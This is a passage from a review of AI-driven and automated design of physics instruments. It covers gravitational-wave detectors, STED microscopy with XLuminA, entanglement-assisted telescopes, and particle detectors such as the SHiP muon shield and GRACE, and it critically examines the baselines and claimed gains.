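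Optical loss could reduce the gains further. Urania assumed a loss of five parts per million at each element, but its simulations treated every beam as perfectly matched to every cavity. Real beams are not. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DC response of an interferometer topology with an L-shaped cavity*, tested the related layout by Zhang's team on a table and found that a mismatch of about 4% could explain the unwanted light at their outputs. A large detector should do better than a first tabletop test, but even small losses hurt squeezed light. If squeezing reduces the noise power to 10% and the light then loses 4% of its strength, ordinary quantum noise fills the gap:

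0.96 × 0.10 + 0.04 ≈ 0.136

The noise power has risen by more than a third. Krenn and colleagues accept that they still need to study mismatch, loss and control in detail.

Whether a detector works at all may depend on how well it can be controlled. Operators have to hold every mirror at exactly the right distance, and with a new layout they have to learn how to get the mirrors there. Two separate lasers would also need to stay in step with extreme precision, so the team proposes splitting one laser near the corner and steering half of the light into each arm. The team also points out that the side-fed arrangement has one fewer distance to control than a Michelson interferometer, and that many of the smaller parts can share a suspended platform.

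The test by Li and colleagues had mixed results for this family of layouts. When they locked the laser to the L-shaped cavity, the light behaved much as it does in a Michelson interferometer, as theory predicted, which should make the layout easier to operate. But a change in the difference between the arms affected the output in the same way as a change in the loop that feeds them, so operators need a way to tell the two apart.

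Manufacturing errors are probably less of a threat. Krenn and colleagues changed individual settings by 1% or 0.1%, then readjusted what operators can easily change, such as laser power. In most cases, the design regained its sensitivity. They also disturbed all the settings at once, 100 times for each design at each of three error sizes. Performance fell, but they considered the loss reasonable. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity, some beam splitters would still need reflectivities accurate to about 0.1%.

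The team argues that most designs do not require extreme changes to LIGO's sites or new kilometres-long vacuum tubes. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, a Space.com article, reports that a few could become upgrades to existing sites after successful tests. But the paper contains no cost estimate, and a three-kilometre filter cavity would be a major project even inside an existing tunnel.

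### No prototype so far

As of March 2026, nobody had built any of Urania's designs, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity. The group suggests testing the key physics of one design in Caltech's 40-metre laboratory and is still asking which design offers the most improvement for the least complexity.

The closest experiment, by Li and colleagues, used arms only about 10 centimetres long. People designed its layout, so the result does not confirm anything the program found. The experiment also measured only how the light responds to very slow changes, not whether the detector is more sensitive. A larger version with suspended mirrors is under construction at Beijing Normal University and should show how hard such a layout is to control.

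### Faster simulators and newer searches

Klimesch, Drori, Adhikari and Krenn have since written *Differometor*, a differentiable simulator to replace Finesse in such searches. According to the Artificial Scientist Lab's documentation, optimisation with Differometor on a graphics processor can be up to 160 times faster than with Finesse on an ordinary processor, and the two programs' sensitivity curves agree closely.

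In one example, Differometor starts with random settings for Voyager's layout and optimises them in about two minutes. Around a third of the attempts beat the original Voyager, but the example doesn't limit light power, and according to the documentation such a solution "probably burns the mirrors". The *Differometor Benchmark* on PyPI, a public set of test problems, includes these limits. It rates beating Voyager as "very difficult" with Voyager's own layout and "hard but doable" with the three-by-three grid. These ratings are informal evidence for the claim that the layout itself matters.

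Differometor still treats light as simple plane waves, so its simulations can't address the objections about beam shape and alignment. Searching for designs that tolerate errors also takes many more simulations. *Graph Neural Networks for Interferometer Simulations* (2025) proposes neural networks as surrogate models for this purpose. Such a network could be useful without being very accurate, because discarding bad designs early could save much of the search time.

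The 2026 searches have improved search methods more than detectors. IfoScout, the program in *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, works with conventional L-shaped detectors. Feng and colleagues compared ADAPT's designs with those of other search methods but not with Voyager. Their set-up closely resembles the Differometor benchmark, where a loss below zero means a design beats Voyager. If their loss uses the same scale, even their best result, 0.075, is slightly worse than Voyager.

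## Microscopes and telescopes

Differometor treats light as simple plane waves. A program that designs microscopes needs a more detailed simulator, because the shape of the focused beam determines how small an object the microscope can show.

### The diffraction limit and the doughnut beam

No lens can focus light to a point. Light waves spread, so two objects blur into one when they are closer together than about

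d = λ / (2 NA)

Here λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. For green light of 532 nanometres and a very good lens with an NA of 1.4, d is 190 nanometres, which is much larger than proteins and many viruses.

Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed one of the first ways round this limit in 1994. Their method, stimulated emission depletion (STED), works on samples that contain fluorescent molecules:

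1. A laser excites the molecules in a spot about 190 nanometres wide.
2. A second laser, with a longer wavelength, shines a doughnut-shaped beam on the same spot. This makes the excited molecules release their energy immediately, as light that a filter blocks.
3. Molecules in the dark centre of the doughnut still fluoresce normally, and the microscope records their light.
4. The microscope moves both beams slightly and repeats the process.

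The diffraction limit applies to the doughnut too, so its hole is not especially small. The gain comes from raising the power. In a strong beam, even the faint light near the centre switches molecules off, and only a tiny region keeps glowing. Its width is roughly

d = λ / (2 NA √(1 + I/Iₛ))

where I is the intensity of the doughnut and Iₛ is the intensity that switches off about half the molecules. If I is 24 times Iₛ, the width falls from 190 to 38 nanometres.

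Physicists make the doughnut with a spiral phase mask, which delays the light by an amount that grows from zero to one full wavelength around a circle. On the axis, light from opposite sides of the mask is half a wavelength out of step and cancels.

### XLuminA's optical table

Most AI in microscopy does not change the microscope's layout. *Self-Driving Microscopes*, for example, reviews AI that automates existing super-resolution instruments. Rodríguez, Arlt and colleagues, including Krenn, instead wanted a program that could find new imaging principles. They published the work in *Nature Communications* in 2024 as *Automated discovery of experimental designs in super-resolution microscopy with XLuminA*.

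XLuminA's component list includes lasers, beam splitters, polarisers, wave plates (which change the polarisation), diffraction gratings and strongly focusing lenses. It also includes spatial light modulators, which are screens whose pixels each delay the light by an adjustable amount. One modulator can imitate a lens or a spiral mask, or produce a pattern nobody has tried. For the larger searches, the group put these parts in a three-by-three grid, where the program can shut off a path by changing how a beam splitter divides the light. Even with coarse steps for each setting, the grid allows about 10^20 arrangements.

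The objective function rewards small, bright spots:

loss = number of bright pixels / total light in those pixels

A pixel counts as bright if its intensity exceeds a chosen fraction of the maximum. A spot that puts 100 units of light into 100 pixels has a loss of 1, and concentrating the same light on 50 pixels lowers the loss to 0.5. Light below the threshold doesn't count, so a faint halo around the spot doesn't increase the loss.

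XLuminA has a differentiable simulator, and most of its speed advantage comes from that. The group compared it with Diffractio, an open-source optics program that can't calculate slopes automatically:

| Task | Speed-up on an ordinary processor | Speed-up on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating how light travels | 2 to 2.5 times | 64 to 80 times |
| Calculating the slopes, at 250 × 250 pixels | 18,000 times | 390,000 times |
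| Completing an optimisation, at 250 × 250 pixels | 840 times | 21,000 times |

A modulator of that size has 62,500 settings, which Diffractio has to test one at a time, so a huge speed-up is unsurprising. Part of the speed-up in the last row comes from changing the optimiser from BFGS to Adam, not from the simulator.

### Designs that people already knew

As a first test, the group had XLuminA reproduce the standard two-lens arrangement that doubles the size of an image. People had fixed the order of the parts, so the program only tuned parameters for two modulators and three distances, using examples of inputs and desired outputs. It found lens-like patterns that also worked on images outside those examples. In the textbook version, the middle distance equals the sum of the other two. XLuminA's distances were 10.14, 5.46 and 7.54 centimetres, so its middle distance was less than a third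 of that sum.

The next two tests were structure searches without training examples. The targets were STED and a technique that Dorn, Quabis and Leuchs demonstrated in 2003. They focused a radially polarised beam, in which the light vibrates along lines running outward from the beam's centre, so tightly that much of the field at the focus pointed along the beam. This part of the field forms an unusually sharp spot.

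In the easier version, the grid already contained the spiral mask and the polarisation converter from the original experiments, and XLuminA only had to find a useful route through them by adjusting 25 settings. In the harder version, it also had to create the patterns on the modulators, which meant adjusting about four million settings for STED and six million for the sharp focus. It again produced a doughnut beam, which is much better evidence that the program can find a principle without being given the key part.

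For the sharp focus, the easier search gave a spot close in size to the original, and the harder search gave a larger one. Neither had the original's side lobes (rings of unwanted light). The preprint of this work, *XLuminA* (Rodríguez, Arlt and colleagues, 2023), described "new superior topologies" for known techniques. The journal version dropped "superior", and its wording fits these results better.

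### A spot 9.45% smaller

XLuminA then found a design that, to the group's knowledge, nobody had described before. It combines the two known techniques. A doughnut beam switches off the outer molecules, as in STED, and the excitation beam has a sharper focus, like the one Dorn and colleagues produced. In simulation, the final spot is 9.45% smaller than with either technique alone.

The 9.45% is the reduction in the spot's area. If the spot shrinks equally in both directions, its width falls by only about 5%, for example from 38 to 36 nanometres. By the STED formula, making the doughnut about 11% more intense would give the same reduction in that example, although more light also damages the fluorescent molecules faster.

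The baseline is also fairly easy to beat. The STED reference uses the standard spiral mask, while XLuminA could adjust about four million pixels. In the gravitational-wave work, Krenn's group gave the human design a better chance by tuning Voyager before the comparison. People have also improved on basic STED since 1994. MINFLUX, a later method from Hell's group, can locate single molecules to within a few nanometres.

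Rodríguez and colleagues argue that even a small gain matters, because human designs rest on clear concepts and an improvement suggests that people have missed one. With four million settings, a gain could also come from fine adjustments without revealing a new concept. Here, though, the physicists traced the gain to the part of the excitation field that points along the beam, which has a sharper focus. The design is therefore more interesting for this idea than for its improvement in resolution.

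The simulations included random errors in the modulators, misalignments of up to a tenth of a millimetre and 1% errors in the beam splitters, so the design doesn't depend on perfect equipment. The fluorescent molecules are a greater uncertainty. XLuminA approximates how they are switched off with a standard absorption formula, rather than simulating how they gain and lose energy over time. It also scores the total light intensity, whereas a molecule that can't rotate responds mainly to the part of the field along its own axis. A laboratory test could show whether the gain persists in a real sample.

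Probably nobody has done that test. *esQueranto* (Armezzani, Jaouni and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from Krenn's group and others, says that several computer-designed experiments in quantum optics have reached the laboratory. It describes XLuminA but mentions no microscope built from XLuminA's designs.

### The telescope paper that was due in August 2025

Krenn (2025) listed a paper called "Quantum-Enhanced Telescopes" in *Towards an Artificial Muse for new ideas in Physics*, slides for a talk in Copenhagen on 20 August. The slide had a row of n's and the word "hopefully" in place of a preprint number.

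The paper doesn't seem to have come out. It is missing from the group's 2025 list in the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *Publikationen*, but that is weak evidence, because the list also omits the AI-Mandel preprint, which does exist. In his slides, Krenn doesn't say what the telescopes would measure or what the program optimised, and he reports no gain over any baseline. So far, AI-designed telescopes have been announced without supporting results.

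Other research shows why telescopes would suit a search program. The finest angle that a telescope can resolve is about λ/D, where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the mirror. If astronomers combine light from two telescopes, D becomes the distance between them, so they can resolve much finer angles. At a wavelength of 500 nanometres, a ten-metre mirror resolves about a hundredth of an arcsecond, while two telescopes 100 kilometres apart could resolve about a millionth.

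Astronomers measure the visibility, which describes how well the light waves at the two telescopes match and how far one is ahead of the other. From many such measurements, they can work out the shape and position of the source. Normally they have to bring the starlight together, and much of it gets lost on the way. Even the best optical fibre, at the wavelengths that suit it best, loses half the light about every 15 kilometres, so only 1% would be left after 100 kilometres.

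Daniel Gottesman, Thomas Jennewein and Sarah Croke proposed a way to avoid this in 2012, which *Development of quantum technologies for optical/infrared interferometry* (2026) cites. A laboratory source sends out a photon in a superposition of going to one telescope and going to the other. Each telescope mixes whatever arrives from the laboratory with whatever arrives from the star, using a beam splitter with two detectors. When each telescope registers one photon, the chance that the matching detectors click is

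P = (1 + V cos(φ − δ)) / 2

V is the strength of the visibility, φ is the phase of the starlight, and δ is the phase of the laboratory photon, which the astronomers can adjust. By counting clicks at different values of δ, they can work out V and φ without moving any starlight between the telescopes.

Half the time, both photons end up at the same telescope and provide no information. The scheme therefore needs about twice as many star photons as a lossless link would. The laboratory photons get lost in fibres too, but the laboratory can keep sending new ones and store those that arrive until a star photon comes. The quantum memories needed to store them are among the hardest parts to build.

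A search program could look for better states to share between the telescopes. *Criteria for optimal entanglement-assisted long baseline telescopy* (2025) presents human-designed schemes that approach the best possible measurement. It suggests numerical searches for good states when some light is lost, and leaves networks of more than two telescopes to future work. Its measure of quality, the quantum Fisher information, would be a natural objective function because doubling the information from each star photon halves the number of photons needed for a given precision.

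Such a design could easily look better than it is if it were compared only with a long, lossy fibre. According to *Do Quantum Measurement Advantages Survive to Astrophysical Inference?* (2026), a fair comparison is with an optical relay that carries the starlight between the telescopes, using the same source, wavelengths and observing time.

### Electron microscopes and a quantum computer

At a typical energy of 100,000 electronvolts, an electron's wavelength is about 4 picometres, a few dozen times shorter than an atom is wide. Because the wavelength is so short, damage to the sample often limits the image. Each electron can break chemical bonds, so a protein or virus tolerates only a limited number of electrons. Measuring the phase of an electron wave with N separate electrons gives a random error of about 1/√N radians. If part of a sample shifts the phase by 0.01 radians, a physicist needs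 about 10,000 electrons to make the error as small as the shift. If a quantum system could add up the shifts from 100 electrons before it was measured, the total would ideally be one radian, which is easy to detect.

Pescoller, Beltrán-Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Coupling free electrons to a trapped-ion quantum computer*, propose using calcium ions for this. The team, which includes Haslinger, would place a chip that traps the ions inside the microscope, with an opening for the electron beam. Each ion serves as a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer:

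1. Lasers put the ion into a superposition of two places and link each place to a different qubit state.
2. An electron flies past close to one of the places. Its electric charge shifts the phase of that half of the superposition more than the other.
3. Lasers bring the halves back together, and the difference in phase, g, turns the qubit. If it started at 0, the chance of finding it at 1 is sin²(g/2).

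The effect depends strongly on the electron's energy. For a separation that experimenters have already achieved, the team's formulas give roughly these values:

| Electron energy (electronvolts) | Chance of flipping the qubit | Chance of disturbing the ion's motion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Slow electrons therefore work best, but they also disturb the ion more. The team suggests slowing the electrons down near the ions, or sending fast ones past several times. Because the phases add up, ten passes at 100,000 electronvolts would raise the chance of a flip from 0.2% to about 17%.

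The microscope would split each electron's wave into several paths, each aimed at a different ion. This entangles the electron with the ions. The electron then crosses the sample, which shifts the phase of each path differently. A suitable measurement of the electron, followed by a correction to the qubits, transfers these shifts to the ions, where the next electron's shifts can add to them.

The instrument would be difficult to build. The trap needs a pressure of about a billionth of a millibar and has to fit into a gap a few millimetres high. Its electric field would also deflect the beam, so electrons would have to arrive in very short pulses when the field is close to zero. In August, News.at's *Österreichische Forscher „pimpen“ Elektronenmikroskop mit Quantencomputer* (2026) reported that the team had shown the advantages mathematically and now wanted to build the instrument at TU Wien.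 Pescoller and colleagues cite experiments that have already achieved a related step, demonstrating entanglement between electrons and photons. Several groups were still trying to prove this entanglement when scilog described Haslinger's work.

AI apparently had no part in the proposal. The physicists chose the layout and derived the interaction from scattering theory, and neither their description of the design nor News.at's report mentions an AI search. According to KopalniaWiedzy.pl, Haslinger thinks AI could suggest experiments in this field that people would struggle to think of. For example, a program might choose the number of ions, the electron's paths and the qubit operations to maximize the information gained per electron.

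It would first need a suitable simulator. Rodríguez and colleagues hope to extend XLuminA to electron beams, because the equation for a matter wave closely resembles the one for a light beam. But XLuminA treats light as a classical wave and can't represent entanglement. The simulator by Armezzani and colleagues combines the quantum states of photons with the shapes of their beams, but it doesn't cover the tightly focused light in XLuminA's microscopes or electrons passing trapped ions.

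## Particle detectors

A program that designs particle detectors has to judge each layout by its average performance over thousands or millions of random events, because two identical protons can hit the same block of iron and produce quite different sprays of particles. Simulators for telescopes, microscopes and gravitational-wave detectors instead calculate one definite result for each layout.

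### What the parts measure

A tracker consists of thin layers that record where a charged particle crosses them. A magnet bends the particle's path, and the size of the bend reveals the momentum. For a particle with one unit of charge and a small bend,

p ≈ 0.3 B L / θ

where p is the momentum in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), B is the magnetic field in tesla, L is the length of the field in metres and θ is the bend in radians. In a field of 1 tesla that is one metre long, a 10 GeV particle bends by 0.03 radians and a 100 GeV particle by only 0.003. If the tracker measures the angle to within 0.0003 radians, the error is 1% for the first particle and 10% for the second. Physicists call the combination of magnet and tracker a spectrometer.

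A calorimeter measures a particle's energy by absorbing the particle completely. The particle sets off a shower of secondary particles. In a sampling calorimeter, thin sensor layers at intervals in the absorber measure part of the shower's energy. Hadrons, such as protons and pions, produce longer and more irregular showers than electrons and photons do, so their energy is harder to measure.

The parts of a detector affect one another. Each tracker layer provides another point on the particle's path but also deflects the particle slightly, an effect called multiple scattering, so adding layers can make the measurement worse.

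### Why the design problem is hard

Physicists usually simulate detectors with Geant4, a program that follows each particle and all its secondaries through the material, using random numbers to decide what happens at each step. According to *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026), a full Geant4 simulation takes about 50 times as much computation as a fast approximate one, or about 500 times as much if it also tracks flashes of light. In liquid argon, a common detector material, each megaelectronvolt (MeV) of deposited energy produces about 40,000 photons.

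Randomness makes this worse. Suppose a shield should let through only one particle in a million. A physicist has to simulate 100 million particles for about 100 to get through, and a count of 100 varies randomly by about 10%. That simulation can't reliably show that one shield is 5% better than another.

A formula would avoid the noise, but nobody can write it down. The probability of a set of detector readings z, given a design θ, is

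p(z | θ) = ∫ p(z | h, θ) p(h | θ) dh

where h stands for a complete history of every collision and secondary particle. Geant4 can produce random examples of h but can't add up all the possible ones. Physicists say that the likelihood is intractable. There is therefore no expression to differentiate, and a program can't directly calculate which way to change the design. Vischia writes that physicists used to simulate a few values of a few design settings and choose among those.

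Mistakes in detector design are expensive. Construction and materials for CMS, one of the large detectors at CERN near Geneva, cost about 500 million Swiss francs, according to *Physics Instrument Design with Reinforcement Learning* (Qasim, Owen and Serra, 2024). Such an experiment can take a decade to build, and physicists then use it for decades.

### One chain from particle to physics result

Design teams often improve one component at a time. The MODE collaboration, a group of physicists and machine-learning researchers, instead wants to optimise everything from the detector's geometry to the final physics result together. In slightly simplified form, Vischia states the problem as

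minimise over θ the average of L(A(R(z)), c(θ)), with x drawn from f(x) and z from p(z | x, θ)

The calculation runs as follows:

1. A collision produces random particles x.
2. The particles cross a detector with design θ and leave readings z.
3. Reconstruction software, R, turns the readings into tracks and energies.
4. An analysis, A, turns these into the quantity that the physicists want to measure.
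5. The loss L combines the quality of that result with the detector's cost, c.

If the other steps are differentiable, a surrogate model can replace Geant4 so that gradient descent works on the whole chain.

Qasim and colleagues show why the whole chain matters with an example from LHCb, another CERN detector. In the early 2000s, physicists had to cut the detector's cost and removed the tracking stations at the magnet. Particles then passed through less material and scattered less, so the detector performed better. A score that only rewarded more measured points per track would have favoured keeping the stations.

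Vischia thinks a program should show the physicist a range of good designs rather than dictate a single best one. The physicist can then choose among them using knowledge that nobody put into the model. The first tests of this approach are small. In one, a program optimised two settings of a detector for neutron imaging. It reached the same solution from different starting points, and its value for one setting matched an independent scan of possible values. Vischia considered optimising a detector on the scale of those at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) out of reach with 2024 computing technology.

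### The SHiP muon shield

The best-studied example is a set of magnets for SHiP (Search for Hidden Particles), a planned CERN experiment. A proton beam will hit a tungsten target, and detectors behind it will look for unknown particles that hardly interact with ordinary matter. The target also releases about 10^11 muons in each one-second burst (Climescu, *The detector system of the SHiP/NA67 experiment at CERN*, 2026). The magnets, which form the muon shield, have to reduce this to about 10^5.

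Iron alone would be impractical, because the fastest muons can cross tens of metres of it. The shield therefore uses magnets to push positive muons to one side and negative muons to the other. But the magnetic field must return in the opposite direction through the outer iron, where it can bend muons back toward the detector. A shape that removes fast muons may also work poorly for slow ones.

Shirobokov, Kagan and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Optimization with Local Generative Surrogates*, described the shield as six magnets with seven dimensions each, or 42 settings. Their objective function adds a penalty for every muon that hits the sensitive area:

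positive muon: √((2.6 − y) / 5.6)
negative muon: √((2.6 + y) / 5.6)

Here y is the muon's sideways position in metres. The penalty for a positive muon is 1 at y = −3, about 0.68 in the middle and 0 at y = 2.6, where the magnets have almost pushed it out. The program therefore gets partial credit for moving a muon in the right direction, which it would not get from a simple count.

The search runs like this:

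```
start from one design with 42 settings
repeat until the score stops improving:
    draw a number of slightly different designs
    send simulated muons through each one with Geant4
    train a neural network on these results
        and on earlier results from similar designs
    use the network to calculate 42 slopes
    change the settings a little in the best direction
```

Given a muon, a shield design and some random numbers, the network generates a position where the muon might arrive, rather than a score. It therefore imitates Geant4's randomness as well as its average result. Because the program retrains it after every step, the network only has to be accurate near the current design. A single network covering the full range of all 42 settings would need far more examples.

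Estimating the slopes with the simulator alone would take 84 runs per step, two for each setting. The surrogate needed far fewer runs than this method in test problems where only a few combinations of settings mattered, but the two were about equally fast when every setting mattered.

Shirobokov and colleagues compared their shield with one from an earlier Bayesian optimisation. That method fits a statistical model to all the results so far and then tests a design that looks promising or very uncertain. Both searches used about 5,000 simulator calls:

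| | Bayesian optimisation | Local surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Objective function (lower is better) | about 3,000 | about 2,200 |
| Length of the magnets | 35.44 m | 33.39 m |
| Weight | 1,270 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

The team checked both shields with muons that neither search had used, so the gain doesn't come from fitting one sample. Saving 220 tonnes of steel would matter to a real experiment. But the baseline came from another program, so the result shows that one search method beat another, not that a program beat an expert. Both programs also used a simplified geometry. The new search only tuned parameters, since people had already decided to put six magnets in a row.

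The shield has since become a standard test problem. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) uses the same 42 settings to test a program that learns how to search. *Global Optimisation of Black-Box Functions with Generative Models in the Wasserstein Space* (2024) reports a shield that is smaller than the Bayesian one but has suboptimal shielding. The paper's objective function combines shielding with the mass of the magnets, so which shield counts as better depends partly on how much the physicists care about each.

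SHiP's own physicists did use such a program. According to *The SHiP experiment at the proposed CERN SPS Beam Dump Facility* (2021), they chose the shield's dimensions with Bayesian optimisation, which reduced both the muon rate and the mass of the magnets. The resulting shield weighed about 1,400 tonnes. The physicists had adjusted the simulated muons to match measurements.

The plans then changed. *SHiP experiment at the SPS Beam Dump Facility* (2025) describes magnets along about 25 metres, with a superconducting first section under study to shorten the shield. In the 2026 plan, a neutrino detector sits inside the shield and uses its magnetic field, which the 2020 objective function did not require. Climescu calls the shield's layout "essentially frozen" but doesn't say which method set its final dimensions. The facility should receive its first beam by 2033, so it will be years before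 anyone can measure how many muons get through.

### Building a detector layer by layer

Qasim and colleagues used reinforcement learning for structure search. Their program, or agent, starts at the front of an empty detector and places one layer at a time. Each action sets the distance to the next layer and the type of layer to put there. The number of layers is not fixed in advance.

The first task was a sampling calorimeter. The agent could choose from three types of sensor layer, which cost 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20 units, and had a total budget of 6. It could therefore afford 50 of the cheapest layers or 30 of the most expensive. It knew only its current position and how much of the budget it had spent. Placing two layers less than 10 millimetres apart brought a penalty of 0.5. Otherwise the reward came at the end:

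S = −[max(0, E₅₀ − 8) + max(0, E₁₀₀ − 5) + max(0, H₅₀ − 25) + max(0, H₁₀₀ − 18)] / 10

E and H are the energy resolutions, in per cent, for electromagnetic particles and hadrons at 50 and 100 GeV. The resolution is the typical spread of the measured energy around its average. Once a resolution reaches its target, further improvement is not rewarded.

The team ran Geant4 once, recorded where the showers deposited their energy, and reused this record for every layout. Testing a design then took only about 0.02 seconds, so 100,000 designs took about half an hour. The agent learned to make good calorimeters within that number:

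| Particles | Baseline resolution | Resolution of the agent's design |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic, 50 GeV | 8.24% | 8.15% |
| Electromagnetic, 100 GeV | 5.94% | 5.83% |
| Hadrons, 50 GeV | 34.13% | 25.27% |
| Hadrons, 100 GeV | 24.48% | 17.79% |

The score calculated with the formula rises from −1.68 to −0.13, and nearly all of the gain comes from hadrons. The agent put more layers near the front, where the short electromagnetic showers develop, and mixed the layer types. Physicists know that calorimeters need this kind of spacing, but the agent was not given that information.

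The baseline was undemanding. Its front and back sections have equal numbers of layers, all 200 micrometres thick, which seems to be the most expensive type. If so, the baseline can have at most 30 layers, and part of the agent's advantage may come from buying thinner, cheaper ones. A specialist might also have noticed this with half an hour of simulator time.

The second task was to design a spectrometer with a one-metre magnet in the middle. The agent chose each tracking station's position and pixel count, from 500 × 500 to 1,000 × 1,000, with a budget of six million pixels. A design with fewer than three stations on either side of the magnet scored badly, but each correctly placed station improved the score by 20 points. These points helped the agent early on, before its design could measure momentum.

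The better of the two baselines, with four equally spaced stations on each side, measured the momentum of 10 GeV particles with a resolution of 5.97%. The agent's design achieved 3.74%. At 100 GeV, the resolution improved from 13.15% to 7.87%. The agent didn't always spread the stations as widely as possible. A longer track gives a more accurate angle, but Qasim and colleagues explain that scattering in a station placed too early would spoil the measurement.

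That explanation may rest on a mistake in the simulator. The team's scattering formula defines Z as the atomic number of the material, which is 14 for silicon, where the standard formula has the charge of the passing particle, which is 1. With the standard formula, one of these silicon layers changes the direction of a 10 GeV particle by about 0.16% of the bend in the magnet. With 14, the figure is 2.2%, and two layers, one on each side of the magnet, together contribute about 3%.

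The reported resolution of 3.74% fits the larger value much better. Pixel size can't explain the 3.74%, because the error from pixels grows with momentum and would be below 0.8% at 10 GeV. If the program does contain this factor, the agent learned to avoid scattering that is 14 times weaker in reality. The best real layout could then look different, and a simulated score alone would not reveal the problem.

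Qasim and colleagues argue that gradient methods could not have found changes like the one at LHCb. This claim is too strong, because a program can make a station gradually thinner until it disappears, just as Urania fades out mirrors. Their other example is harder for gradient methods. At NA62, also at CERN, physicists added a second small calorimeter downstream after the experiment had started, because it helped reject unwanted events. A gradient search could have found this only if its starting design had already included a calorimeter there to adjust.

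In *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design*, Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues (2026) gave the same two tasks to four language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models, which had no special training, received the rules and the best designs so far and proposed complete layouts. After 350 proposals, all four had beaten the baselines overall, but none had beaten the reinforcement-learning agent.

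The gap almost closed on the calorimeter when the language model chose the number and types of layers and a conventional optimiser adjusted their positions after each proposal. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this combination scored −0.09, compared with −0.07 for the agent in the same test, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. The combination needed about 10,000 simulated designs. On the spectrometer, the agent still had the best resolution at 10 GeV.

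These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the team calls the tasks "intentionally simplified", and people still chose the possible actions, the budget and the reward. An expert design for a real detector would be a much more useful baseline than equal spacing.

### GRACE: from a paper to a simulated detector

Hill and Ryoo's GRACE starts a step earlier. It can take a request in ordinary language or a published paper about an experiment, and it works as follows:

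1. A language model extracts the goal, the constraints and the detector's dimensions. If the input is a paper, GRACE takes the design from it but not the measured performance.
2. The model plans the steps and chooses how detailed the simulation should be.
3. A tool writes a geometry file based on a box, a cylinder or a set of towers pointing at the collision.
4. Geant4 simulates the detector.
5. GRACE checks the output against textbook physics. For example, a detector can't record more photons than the particles produced.
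6. The model proposes changes, tests some of them and writes a report.

The tests used Claude Sonnet. In one, Hill and Ryoo asked for a calorimeter to measure electrons. GRACE compared three crystals and preferred lead tungstate towers, which CMS also uses. Hill and Ryoo see this as a sign of sound physical reasoning, but their prompt had already named CMS and its lead tungstate towers as an example.

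The reported improvement is also too large. Hill and Ryoo report that towers improved the average resolution by 38.7%, from 2.26% to 1.38%, but their three values for the single block (3.30%, 1.49% and 0.95%) average 1.91%. The improvement is therefore about 28%, and the towers were worse than the block at the highest of the three energies.

The historical tests used papers on two liquid argon detectors. DarkSide-50 searched for dark matter, and ProtoDUNE-SP was a prototype for the neutrino experiment DUNE. GRACE gave each detector 75 photomultiplier tubes (sensitive light detectors) and proposed increasing the number to 100.

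Neither starting point was right. DarkSide-50 had 38 tubes, and ProtoDUNE-SP collected light with bars and light traps. The simulated performance was also far from reality:

| | DarkSide-50 | ProtoDUNE-SP |
|---|---|---|
| Detected photons per MeV in GRACE's simulation | about 1,474 | about 653 |
| Detected photons per MeV in the real detector | about 8,000 | 1.9 |
| Gain that GRACE reported from 100 tubes | 205% at 5 MeV | 33% |

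One would expect a 33% gain from a third more tubes, and GRACE calculated it from that ratio without simulating the new layout. The DarkSide figure is hard to believe, because a third more tubes should not triple the light. Hill and Ryoo's suggestion that the extra tubes catch photons lost at the edges doesn't explain why the gain was much smaller at low energies. An error in the simulation or the analysis is more likely.

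### Agreement with known upgrades

Hill and Ryoo judged the proposals against what the two collaborations did next. DarkSide-20k, the successor to DarkSide-50, will have more than 8,200 silicon light-sensor modules covering 21 square metres. DUNE also plans to cover much more of its detector with sensors. GRACE had proposed more sensors in both cases, so Hill and Ryoo concluded that its changes were in the same direction as the real upgrades.

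Hill and Ryoo made this comparison themselves, after seeing the results, and set no threshold for what would count as disagreement. They acknowledge that GRACE didn't propose silicon sensors or improved light traps, which were central to the real upgrades. They also acknowledge that GRACE's proposals follow well-known principles, and that they have shown no case in which GRACE and the physicists disagreed.

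The value of such a match depends on how likely it would be without any design skill:

strength of evidence = P(match if GRACE designs well) / P(match if it only follows a simple rule)

A program that always answered "add more sensors" would have matched both upgrades, so both probabilities are close to 1. Their ratio is therefore also close to 1, and the match is very weak evidence of GRACE's ability.

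The language model may also have known the answer from its training. GRACE is supposed to use only information that predates the paper, but this rule can't remove what the model has already learned, and physicists had published descriptions of DarkSide-20k by 2018.

A new design that works is much stronger evidence, because the system can't have copied it from the literature and the experiment could have failed. PyTheus passed this kind of test when physicists in Nanjing built its design for entangling independent photons. For a large detector, the same test would take many years, so historical comparisons are still worth doing. They would be more convincing if they used upgrades that the collaborations announced after the model's training, and proposals specific enough to be wrong.

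### Plans and hardware

Physicists have probably not yet used a new layout proposed by a program to build or change a large particle detector. SHiP's shield comes closest, but people designed the layout and the program only chose its dimensions. In their June 2026 survey of AI agents in the field (*AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*), Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues name GRACE as the only agent for designing detectors. Most of the others analyse data or run simulations.

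Accelerator builders are also using automated design. *Data-Driven Optimisation of Superconducting Magnets at CEA Paris-Saclay* (2026) describes ALESIA, a platform that optimises eight magnets for the Electron-Ion Collider, a planned machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The magnets will control the spin of the electrons before they collide. For the collider's detectors, physicists have used Bayesian optimisation to improve a device that tells pions from kaons. *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* describes AID2E, a framework that combines this method with surrogates and reinforcement learning to reduce the number of slow simulations.

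The most ambitious plans are for machines that have not been built. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (Aarrestad, Abdelhamid et al., 2026) proposes optimising accelerators, detectors and costs together. Lukas Heinrich, who co-wrote the *Nature* review, also contributed to this paper. It lists FCC-ee, a proposed electron-positron collider at CERN, and the second phase of DUNE as projects where AI could improve already well-developed designs.

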